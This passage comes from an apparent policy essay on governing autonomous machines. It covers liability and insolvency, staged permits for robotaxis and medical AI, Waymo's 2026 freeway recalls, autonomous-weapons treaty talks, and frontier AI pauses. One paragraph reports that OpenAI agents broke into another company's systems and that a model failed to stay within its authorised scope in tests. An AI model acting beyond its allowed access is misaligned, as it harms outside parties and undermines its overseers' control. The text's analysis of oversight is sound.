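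The same arithmetic can give the opposite result under different assumptions. If a few terrible crashes turned the public against automated cars and delayed the later stage by a year, about 24,500 more people would die, which equals 35 years of lives saved at the early rate. Early release would also do less good if makers could improve their cars just as quickly in simulation and on test tracks. If cars that seemed 10% safer were really 10% more dangerous, they would cause 700 extra deaths a year at first. Telling those two cases apart before release is a hard statistical problem.

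Even RAND's most permissive policy requires someone to judge that the cars are safer than human drivers, which NHTSA does not currently do before they are sold. The study is therefore good evidence against demanding near-perfection, but weak evidence against requiring some proof of safety. Its findings also don't carry over easily to machines that replace something fairly safe. For example, if approval delays a tray-carrying robot by a year, the main effect is that nurses carry more trays.

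### Liability compared with regulation

If nobody approves a machine in advance, much of a firm's incentive to be careful has to come from the threat of paying for accidents. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation and identified four things that determine which works better.

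| | Liability works better when | Regulation works better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | firms know more about the risks and precautions | the regulator knows more, perhaps from research or data on many firms |
| Ability to pay | the firm can pay for all the harm it might do | the harm could exceed the firm's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | victims can easily tell who harmed them | the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people |
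| Administrative cost | accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | compliance is cheap to check and lawsuits are expensive |

Knowledge is the strongest point in liability's favour. A robot's maker may know that another month of testing on wet floors would prevent more injuries than a better camera, while a regulator may never have thought of either. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows how the threat of damages can put this knowledge to use. Let $x$ be what a firm spends on care, $p(x)$ the probability of an accident and $h$ the harm. Under strict liability the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so it tries to minimise

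$$x + p(x)h.$$

A firm that must pay for the harm it causes bears the total cost to society, so it has a reason to choose the best level of care. A court only has to measure the harm afterwards.

But the main rule in accident law is negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than it should have. A court then has to work out how much care was worthwhile, which requires much of the knowledge that regulators lack. A careful firm also has little reason to do less of a risky activity, because it doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. The argument that firms know more than regulators is therefore much stronger as a case for strict liability than for the existing law as a whole.

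Shavell's other conditions hold for some machines more than others. Someone hit by a self-driving car usually knows which car it was, and a large company can pay for one crash. A patient who gets the wrong dose because a software agent altered a medication order may never learn why she became ill. Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control the risks behind ordinary accident claims, and that regulation should directly constrain serious hazards to health or the environment.

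### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes is "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets.

Suppose a robot company could pay $500,000 a year for a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth

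$$(0.02 - 0.01) \times \$100\text{ million} = \$1\text{ million}$$

a year to society, twice its cost. If the company has only $20 million in assets, that is the most it can lose, so under strict liability the precaution is worth only

$$(0.02 - 0.01) \times \$20\text{ million} = \$200{,}000$$

to the company. A company that cares only about its expected costs will not buy it. It would need more than $50 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

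Shavell found that a negligence rule makes the problem less severe, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability entirely. If the courts regard the precaution as proper care, buying it saves the company its whole expected payment of $400,000 (2% of $20 million). That is still less than the precaution costs, but the company would now need only $25 million in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile.

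Limited assets also encourage companies to enter businesses that do more harm than good. Without the precaution, this company's accidents would cost society an average of $2 million a year, but under strict liability it would expect to pay only $400,000. If the business produced $1 million a year in benefits, the company would profit even though society would lose an average of $1 million a year overall.

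Compulsory insurance is the most common remedy. Few companies in this position would buy full cover voluntarily, because 80% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on their victims. Suppose the law requires $100 million of cover, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. If the insurer can see whether the company has taken the precaution, it charges $1 million a year if the company has and $2 million if it hasn't. The company then saves $1 million on its premium by spending $500,000 on the precaution.

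If the insurer cannot tell whether a company has taken the precaution, the premium is the same either way. A fully insured company then gains nothing from the precaution, whereas it would have gained $200,000 without insurance. Shavell's example was a nuclear plant, where an insurer can verify a safety device more easily than the quality of staff training. Similarly, an insurer can check that a robot has an emergency stop, but it may struggle to judge how thoroughly the maker tested a learned model. Insurers also have little accident history from which to set premiums for new machines, and they may refuse to cover the largest losses.

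Governments could instead require a minimum amount of capital. With $60 million at stake, a company would gain $600,000 from the precaution under strict liability and would buy it. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, points out that such a rule also excludes some people who should take part. It would keep the company with $20 million out of the market, even though that company might be willing to take the precaution and able to bear the remaining expected harm of $1 million a year. The best minimum in Shavell's model is therefore always below the full harm. Owners may also move assets out of reach after they qualify.

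In Shavell's model, care changes the probability of an accident. A speed limiter on a robot may instead make the injury less severe. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied this kind of care and found that banning judgment-proof parties from the activity completely could be best.

Punitive damages address a different problem, which is that some victims never successfully sue. If only one in four does, a solvent company pays for a quarter of the harm it does, and courts can restore its incentive to prevent harm by awarding four times the damages. But a company with $20 million loses all of it whether the court awards $100 million or $400 million. If it has to pay after only one accident in four, the precaution is worth $50,000 a year to it under either award.

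Even a rich company may have too little reason to be careful in a care home. Shavell notes in his survey of accident law that courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so they award little when an elderly person dies. He suggests adding fines paid to the state to strengthen the incentive without changing what the family receives. Fines would not help with insolvency, though, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

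*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) favours using liability and regulation together in many cases, because what regulators know and what firms can pay are both limited. A regulator could require the robot company to take the $500,000 precaution, but only if it knew that the precaution existed.

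## The view that permission should widen as evidence accumulates

A regulator cannot require a precaution against a hazard nobody has noticed, and people discover some hazards only by using the machine. Supporters of staged permission therefore want use to begin early but on a small scale.

### Learning from small exposures

Staged permission is an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. A small trial provides some knowledge of a machine's harms while few people depend on the machine, so it is still easy to withdraw.

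Suppose delivery robots have a hidden fault that injures someone on one trip in 10,000, and the operator needs two weeks after the first injury to find the cause and withdraw them. If the robots make $n$ trips a week, the expected number of injuries is

$$1 + 2 \times \frac{n}{10{,}000}.$$

That comes to 21 injuries at 100,000 trips a week and 1.2 at 1,000. The small trial prevents most of the injuries that would follow the first one while people were still working out what had gone wrong. The first injury still happens, but after about ten weeks on average instead of within a day.

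A much rarer fault would probably go undetected in the trial. If it injures someone on one trip in 10 million, a year at 1,000 trips a week has only about a 0.5% chance of revealing it, unless the fault also causes near misses that someone records. Staging therefore protects better against common faults than against rare ones, and the rare ones may matter most in high-consequence settings.

Widening permission slowly also does harm if the new machine is safer than what it replaces. But widening it in stages fits fairly well with Kalra and Groves's finding that waiting for near-perfect self-driving cars leads to more deaths, because staging allows imperfect cars on some roads early.

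Any such scheme needs five parts:

- a bounded first use, small enough for someone to watch it closely and stop it
- measures that the parties fix in advance, so that nobody can pick the flattering ones later
- thresholds for widening the permission
- triggers for narrowing it
- a named person or body that makes the decision

Without triggers for narrowing, a staged scheme is just a slow form of approval.

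### California's permits for driverless cars

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether their operators may charge passengers. According to the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a maker must tell the DMV its car's "operational design domain", meaning the places and conditions it designed the car to drive in. The DMV issues a permit if it finds no unreasonable risk, and the maker must get the DMV's approval again before expanding the area.

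Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has expanded in this way. In August 2023 the Commission approved paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and more of northern and southern California in November 2025. The Commission did not approve passenger service for that last expansion until August 2026.

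California's DMV rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing phase must cover 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The old rules excluded heavy vehicles altogether. The maker must also prepare a safety case and report miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. The Commission's separate robotaxi requirements are unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026).

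The rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. This matters because a regulator that can only suspend a whole permit may hesitate to do so. Local emergency officials can close an area temporarily, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

Police can now send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars commits a moving violation. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, says that adding a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, though he sees some merit in the argument that keeping count of violations is enough.

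California's scheme is more definite about when to widen permission than when to narrow it. The DMV may use its judgement to restrict a company "when necessary for public safety", but the scheme sets no number of incidents at which it must act.

### Approving software changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans. A maker normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than a learned model, which its maker might improve every few months by training it on more data. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later.

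The maker submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will carry out and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks, individually and in combination. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again.

Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans from two models of scanner, and its maker hopes to add a third. The plan could require the maker to collect a set number of scans from the new scanner and keep the test scans out of the training data. The maker could then release the update under the plan only if the program finds at least 92% of strokes on the new scanner and does no worse than before on the old ones. If the maker wants the program to look for tumours instead, the maker needs a new application, because changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use.

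An early case was Caption Health's software, which guides medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in February 2020.

Many makers get a device cleared by showing it is equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has a change plan, the law requires them to compare theirs with the version the FDA reviewed, not one its maker changed later. Otherwise, small changes could add up over a chain of comparisons, leading to a device quite unlike anything the agency had examined.

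These plans largely solve the problem of makers leaving known faults in place while they wait for approval, because the FDA judges the test once instead of every result. But the maker runs the test, often on stored scans, and an update that passes may reach every hospital at once. The plan limits how far the software can change but does not limit how many patients a bad change can affect. Withdrawing a bad update still depends mostly on the ordinary recall system.

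### Levels of Earned Autonomy

Eide and Holt would tie permission much more closely to the place of use. Their ARC proposal has three layers. In the first, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests check the AI model. In the second, an independent body assesses the whole robot under a scheme called CRAB. In the third, "Levels of Earned Autonomy" authorises one robot to do one class of task at one site. ARC is an unreviewed preprint from Wybe Labs, the firm that wrote both CRAB and the earned-autonomy scheme. Neither scheme is an adopted standard.

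Autonomy runs from A0, which is remote control, to A5, which has no limits on where or how the robot works. The scheme deliberately provides no route to A5. A robot that physically assists people cannot go above A2 and needs live supervision. One that takes part in clinical procedures cannot go above A1, and one that learns on site cannot go above A3. Evidence from a care home does not count towards permission to work in a private house.

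Eide and Holt's example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. It starts at A2, under supervision. To reach A3, where it could work for long periods with nobody watching, it needs:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, counting only those that the robot's behaviour made necessary
- a score of at least 98% for following a fixed routine when something goes wrong, in which it secures what it is holding, announces its status, moves to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits
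- no unresolved incident as serious as a near miss or a minor injury

The limit on interventions is tighter than it looks. Over 400 hours it allows

$$400 \times \frac{0.25}{100} = 1$$

intervention, and after a second one the robot would need 800 hours to bring its rate back down. This could discourage a nurse from pressing the stop button, especially if her manager is keen to reduce supervision. The 98% score depends heavily on how often the robot gets into trouble. A robot that has had ten problems fails if it mishandles one of them, while a robot that has had only one problem can pass on the strength of that single success. And 400 hours is in any case too short to reveal much about rare injuries.

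The strongest part of the scheme is how it narrows permission. If the robot's figures fall below the required level, the scheme automatically suspends its permission and lowers it one autonomy level, so nobody has to make an unpopular decision. A near miss or minor injury also triggers suspension. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, ends the permission.

The site operator and a named person there decide whether to grant permission, so the family of an injured resident would know whom to ask for an explanation. But the operator has probably paid for the robot and wants more work from it. Eide and Holt leave open which outside body should have the power to audit or revoke the robot's credentials, and they have not yet fully specified how assessors would build and score the CRAB tests.

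| | California's permits | FDA change plans | Levels of Earned Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded first use | tests with a safety driver, later a limited area | the version the FDA reviewed | one supervised robot, task and site |
| Measures | test miles, safety case, reported failures | tests named in the plan | hours, interventions, handling of problems, incidents |
| Threshold for widening | 50,000 miles per test phase, then the DMV's judgement | pass marks in the plan | 400 hours and the other limits |
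| Trigger for narrowing | the DMV's judgement | a failed test blocks an update; recalls deal with released ones | automatic, after incidents or poor figures |
| Decision-maker | the DMV, with the Commission for paid rides | the FDA for the plan, the maker for each update | site operator and a named person |

### Waymo's freeway service

*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that Waymo prepared for freeways by testing its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, and by developing procedures with the California Highway Patrol. The Public Utilities Commission approved freeway driving in March 2024, and Waymo waited some 20 months before carrying the public on them.

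- November 2025: Waymo began freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.
- April 2026: On six occasions, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.
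- 18 May: Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- June: Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It had not yet described a finished remedy in the first version of its report, which it filed with NHTSA on 17 June, but by 29 June all its driverless cars had new software.
- Late June and July: Freeway driving resumed. Waymo's amended report gives 25 June as the start, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July.
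- 5 and 6 November: Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, gives the dates.
- 9 November: Three more cars entered closed lanes. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo had narrowed its operations three days earlier to reduce its cars' exposure to closures.
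- 11 November: The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day.
- 19 November: Waymo filed two more recalls, one of them for closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it was still working on the remedy.

At the end of November there was still no final fix. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the closed-lane recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and that Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways for the moment.

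Supporters of staged permission can fairly say that the harm stayed small. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane entries since 1 October. The DMV acted six days after the entries on Route 101, and Waymo's rides on city streets continued. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the DMV acted by adding a restriction to Waymo's existing permit, the sort of targeted measure the April rules describe.

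Some of this was luck, though. Even if the 11 entries were independent, 11 in a row without an injury is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true injury rate of up to 24% per entry, because $0.76^{11} \approx 0.05$. Work zones are dangerous. La Nación's *El DMV de California prohíbe vehículos sin conductor en las autopistas* (2026) cites federal figures of about 850 deaths in work-zone crashes in 2024, roughly a fifth of them pedestrians or workers.

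The failure of Waymo's remedy counts against the view. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car down. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions. The new entries into construction zones may have had a different cause, since the June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system and the November one also covers the sixth, but they would still have put road workers at risk.

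The remedy may also have looked successful for about three months. The dates in the recalls suggest that no car entered a closed lane between the resumption and 1 October. If so, the remedy would have passed a summer-long trial. Waymo extended freeway rides to Austin in September. NHTSA does not approve remedies in advance, and according to Waymo's recall report, the company's own safety committee imposed the spring restrictions. Since 11 November, Waymo has had to convince the DMV before it can return to California's freeways.

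The entries on 9 November are more troubling because Waymo had just narrowed its own operations. Koopman had warned in June, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, that such restrictions are hard to make work in practice. He counted three problems, the other two being flooded roads and stopped school buses, where Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and more incidents followed.

The type of restriction seems to matter a good deal. A ban on freeways needs only a map, but a rule that keeps cars out of construction zones works only if the company knows where every zone is or the car recognises the cones, which it had failed to do. When an authority narrows a permission, it should choose a boundary that the machine can stay within without using the ability in doubt. For the same reason, a care home that worries about how its tray robot behaves around residents should keep the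 robot behind a door rather than tell it to avoid them.

Waymo's overall safety record would not have revealed the problem either. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Both figures could be accurate even if the cars handle closed lanes badly, because closed lanes make up so little of their driving. A staged scheme needs triggers for particular dangerous events as well as averages.

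### Arbitrary thresholds

Nobody has shown that 400 hours is a better threshold than 300 or 4,000, and Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated their numbers empirically. A large company could easily meet California's threshold of 50,000 miles, since fifty test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would reach it in ten days.

An arbitrary threshold for evidence can still be useful if everyone knows it in advance. Without one, a company eager to expand will tend to judge whatever evidence it has sufficient, and a busy official may agree. The exact threshold also matters less when the next step is small and easy to reverse. A tray robot needs little new evidence to move from one ward to two, with a nurse in each, but far more to move into private homes, where a resident may be alone with it all night.

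That reply fails if a single error could kill many people. A small step may then be as dangerous as a large one, and no practical number of hours would show that the error is rare enough. Even for ordinary risks, meeting a threshold should be required but should not count as proof of safety. California's rules partly reflect this, since a company that has driven the required 50,000 miles must still produce a safety case and satisfy the DMV.

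### Early users as test subjects

In May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. Slade told CBS News that he thought they were going to die. He had chosen to get into the car, but the people who work in such zones never agreed to take part.

Medical trials normally require participants' consent and an ethics committee's approval, and many have a board that can stop the trial early. Staged permission often includes a similar power to stop, but usually requires neither consent nor ethics approval. Local governments in California cannot refuse on their residents' behalf either. San Diego's transit agency protested Waymo's latest expansion, partly because it thought cities and counties should have a say. The Commission's staff replied that this was a broader policy matter outside the scope of their review.

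Any first use is an experiment on somebody, even after full approval. Staging reduces the number of people involved, but it is still unfair that residents of the first ward bear a risk so that residents of later wards get a safer robot. A care home could reduce this unfairness by starting in the staff canteen, where people can consent and move out of the way, and by carrying insurance that pays injured people without making them prove fault. But a trial among nurses shows little about how a robot will behave around people with dementia, so some vulnerable residents will eventually have to go first.

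### Permissions that are hard to withdraw

People come to rely on a permission. Engadget notes that losing freeways could change the routes, length and cost of Waymo's rides. La Nación reports that freeway access had shortened trips along the San Francisco Peninsula that used to take more than 45 minutes. Expansion also tends to attract organised support. The Commission received 29 responses in favour of Waymo's latest expansion and two protests. Many supporters had good reasons. Some were groups that represent blind people, who cannot drive themselves.

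The November ban shows that a state can withdraw a permission from a large company. But the freeway service was only a year old, and passengers could still ride on city streets. A similar ban would be much harder to impose in ten years if taxi firms had closed and people had chosen homes and jobs that depended on robotaxis. The Collingridge dilemma recurs at each stage because each time permission is widened, it becomes harder to withdraw.

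Good design can reduce the problem. A permission can expire unless the company renews it with fresh evidence, so doing nothing narrows it. Eide and Holt's automatic suspension has a similar effect, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act includes powers to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Operators can also keep an alternative available. A care home with enough staff to carry trays by hand can switch off its robot as soon as something goes wrong. But those staff cost money even when the robot works well, and a manager with a tight budget will be tempted to let them go.

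## The view that some capabilities should be held back

Some people want governments and developers to refuse certain permissions from the start because permissions are hard to withdraw. They also doubt that institutions can always catch up. If nobody can make the overseers strong enough in time, they argue, the only remaining option is to limit the machine. In Ashby's terms, they would reduce the number of possible disturbances because the regulator cannot produce more responses.

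The proposal comes in three forms:

- A **permanent ban** forbids a use however well machines perform it. A government might never let care robots restrain residents by force.
- A **conditional limit** lasts until something specific changes. Care robots might have to leave insulin alone until an inspectorate exists that can test how they handle it.
- A **general slowing** holds back the development of all advanced systems, whatever people want them for.

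A ban needs a reason that would still hold if the machines improved, while a conditional limit needs a condition that someone can check. Such a limit resembles prior approval, but its condition may concern the institutions rather than the machine, and it may cover development as well as use. A general slowdown delays useful systems as well as dangerous ones, so its supporters have to show that the danger is widespread or that nobody can tell in advance which systems are dangerous.

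### Which weapons count as autonomous

Autonomous weapons are the main candidate for a permanent ban. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes them as weapons that a person activates but that then select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses every target by remote control is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

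Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In September 2026, its group of governmental experts agreed on a working definition based on what a system "is capable of" doing. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. A maker therefore cannot escape the definition by calling its weapon a surveillance drone. The definition probably also covers the guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

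The chair's explanation leaves a fine line between choosing targets and describing them. If a commander picks out a particular tank formation and the weapon attacks only that, the weapon apparently falls outside the definition. If she tells it to destroy any tanks it finds in a valley, it counts as autonomous because it has to determine which objects are tanks.

### What the American directive requires

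The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It permits weapons that fire without human approval, though people often mistake it for a ban on them. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may satisfy this by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

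Under the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, most such weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or get the operator's input. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

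The directive therefore requires prior approval, but from the same department that wants the weapon. It binds nobody outside the department, and the department can rewrite it. Demand for these weapons is also growing. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

### What a treaty would prohibit or regulate

A treaty would probably combine a few prohibitions with a longer list of restrictions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's provisional December draft, has this structure. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) summarises the stricter prohibitions that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants.

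| | US directive (2023) | Expert group's draft (December 2025) | ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | must pass realistic tests | no use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | prohibited |
| Weapons that target people | allowed, usually after senior review | states "should" restrict use to military objects | prohibited |
| Other autonomous weapons | usually two senior reviews | limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | limits on development and use |

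Much of the draft restates existing law, such as the prohibitions on weapons that nobody could use lawfully and on deliberate attacks on civilians. Its restrictions go further than that law. States should be able to switch a weapon off in time, or build in a way for it to disable itself. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human involvement, including by learning during the operation. These measures are close to staged permission, because they confine a weapon to a place and a period in which its commander can foresee what it will do.

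The ICRC's prohibition on targeting people is a permanent ban, because it would apply even to a weapon that never mistook a farmer for a soldier. Supporters therefore need a moral reason for it, such as the belief that only a human should decide to kill another human. The prohibition on unpredictable weapons is more like a conditional limit, since better engineering could make a weapon predictable enough to be allowed.

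The text the experts adopted in September is weaker than many of them wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. But a rule that covers only use applies when an army already owns the weapon and may badly want to fire it. France listed further gaps at a meeting the following week, including how states should review modified weapons. If a weapon's software changes every month, its original legal review could soon be out of date.

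### What the Geneva talks decided

The review conference in November 2026 was supposed to settle what would happen to the experts' text. Countries had discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 member states of the convention that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. By September there were 70, a majority of the 128 members, according to Human Rights Watch. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

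The convention decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Stanciuc, drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, writes that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers such as the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats.

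The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The experts will report in 2028 and may recommend whether the instrument should be binding. A binding treaty remains possible, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said, but the countries that opposed one in November can still block it in 2028.

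Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this. Governments did the same for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. South Africa favours a mandate to negotiate a treaty but, in remarks transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, warned against leaving the convention because it feared that rival forums would deepen the divisions. An outside treaty could be much stricter, but it would probably bind few of the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

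### The military case and the case against it

Speed is the clearest advantage of autonomous weapons. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and if a person had to approve each shot, some would come too late. Autonomy also lets a drone carry on when an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot.

Supporters also expect greater precision. Russia told the September meeting that such weapons have big advantages and could significantly reduce harm under the laws of war. The argument has some merit, because a machine does not panic or seek revenge, and a commander can set it to hold fire when a target is doubtful, since losing the machine kills no one on its own side.

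But fewer errors per attack do not guarantee fewer errors in total. Suppose soldiers choose the wrong target in 2% of attacks and an autonomous weapon does so in 0.5%. If the weapon is so cheap and safe for its owner that an army makes ten times as many attacks, 100 attacks become 1,000, and the number of wrong targets rises from

$$100 \times 0.02 = 2 \quad\text{to}\quad 1{,}000 \times 0.005 = 5.$$

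Identical software adds another danger, because a thousand drones may all make the same mistake on the same day.

The remaining military argument is deterrence. A country with few soldiers could use autonomous drones to inflict heavy losses on an invader, and a country that gives them up may tempt a neighbour that still has them to attack. But the speed of autonomous weapons, which helps defenders, can also make a crisis more dangerous. If both sides' weapons respond within seconds, one false alarm could start a battle before any commander has looked at the evidence.

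Opponents add that nobody may be properly accountable for an attack that nobody specifically ordered. Under the experts' draft, people and states remain responsible, but a prosecutor may struggle to show that a commander foresaw a particular strike. The UN human rights office also warned that, without a prohibition, armed groups and criminals could more easily obtain weapons that target people. That may be the best argument for an early prohibition, since a prohibition does little once anyone can buy the weapon.

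Public evidence from the battlefield settles little. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts, but not widely. Available reports often do not show how much a human was involved in a given attack, so neither side can point to a reliable error rate. The case for a ban seems strongest for weapons that hunt people, because they may have to recognise that someone is wounded or trying to surrender. It is weakest for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, where a human veto would lead to deaths and there are few civilians to hit.

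### Conditional limits on frontier AI

Conditional limits have been tried mainly by frontier AI developers, who imposed them on themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy sorted models by how dangerous their abilities were, set out the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with those abilities.

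Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy around published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause now depends on how close Anthropic's rivals are as well as on its own safeguards, which it can control, so in a tight race the conditions for pausing may never be met.

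OpenAI paused some work on its models several times in 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems. In August it announced a two-week halt to some training of its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

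These pauses are good evidence that companies can stop despite competition, but weaker evidence that voluntary limits protect the public. Most of them followed a failure, and OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what was safe enough to resume. Shelving the release is more encouraging because the company acted on a test result before the public had the model.

### Calls to slow the whole field

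In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

The companies firmly committed to less than their rhetoric suggested. The only step Anthropic promised to take on its own was to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Outside evaluators may make a company more careful, but admitting them does not by itself slow development. The steps that would slow the field need other companies and governments to take part.

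Some of those whose cooperation matters most have declined to support a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited Meta's own delay as an example, so he seems to accept conditional limits on single products but not a general slowdown. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors.

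### Whether anyone would use the delay

Holding back a capability helps governance catch up only if someone builds the necessary institutions in the meantime. If a new kind of AI agent would be ready in one year and a competent inspectorate in three, a two-week pause would close about 2% of the two-year gap. Two weeks may be long enough for a company to repair a faulty test environment, but not for a government to hire inspectors and write rules.

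The weapons talks give some reason for pessimism, since more than ten years of discussion produced a definition and a plan for two more years of work. But no moratorium was in force, so the talks do not show what governments would do during a real delay. Countries already buying the weapons lost nothing when the talks went on for years. If armies had to wait for agreed rules, their governments would have a strong reason to finish writing them.

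This view favours limits that end when a named institution is ready over pauses of a fixed length. A robot company that cannot sell to hospitals until a test laboratory opens will want the laboratory to open. But anyone who wants the robots kept out for good can turn the temporary limit into a permanent ban by blocking the laboratory's budget. A deadline by which the government must open the laboratory or justify the limit again would reduce that risk.

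### Whether rivals would slow too

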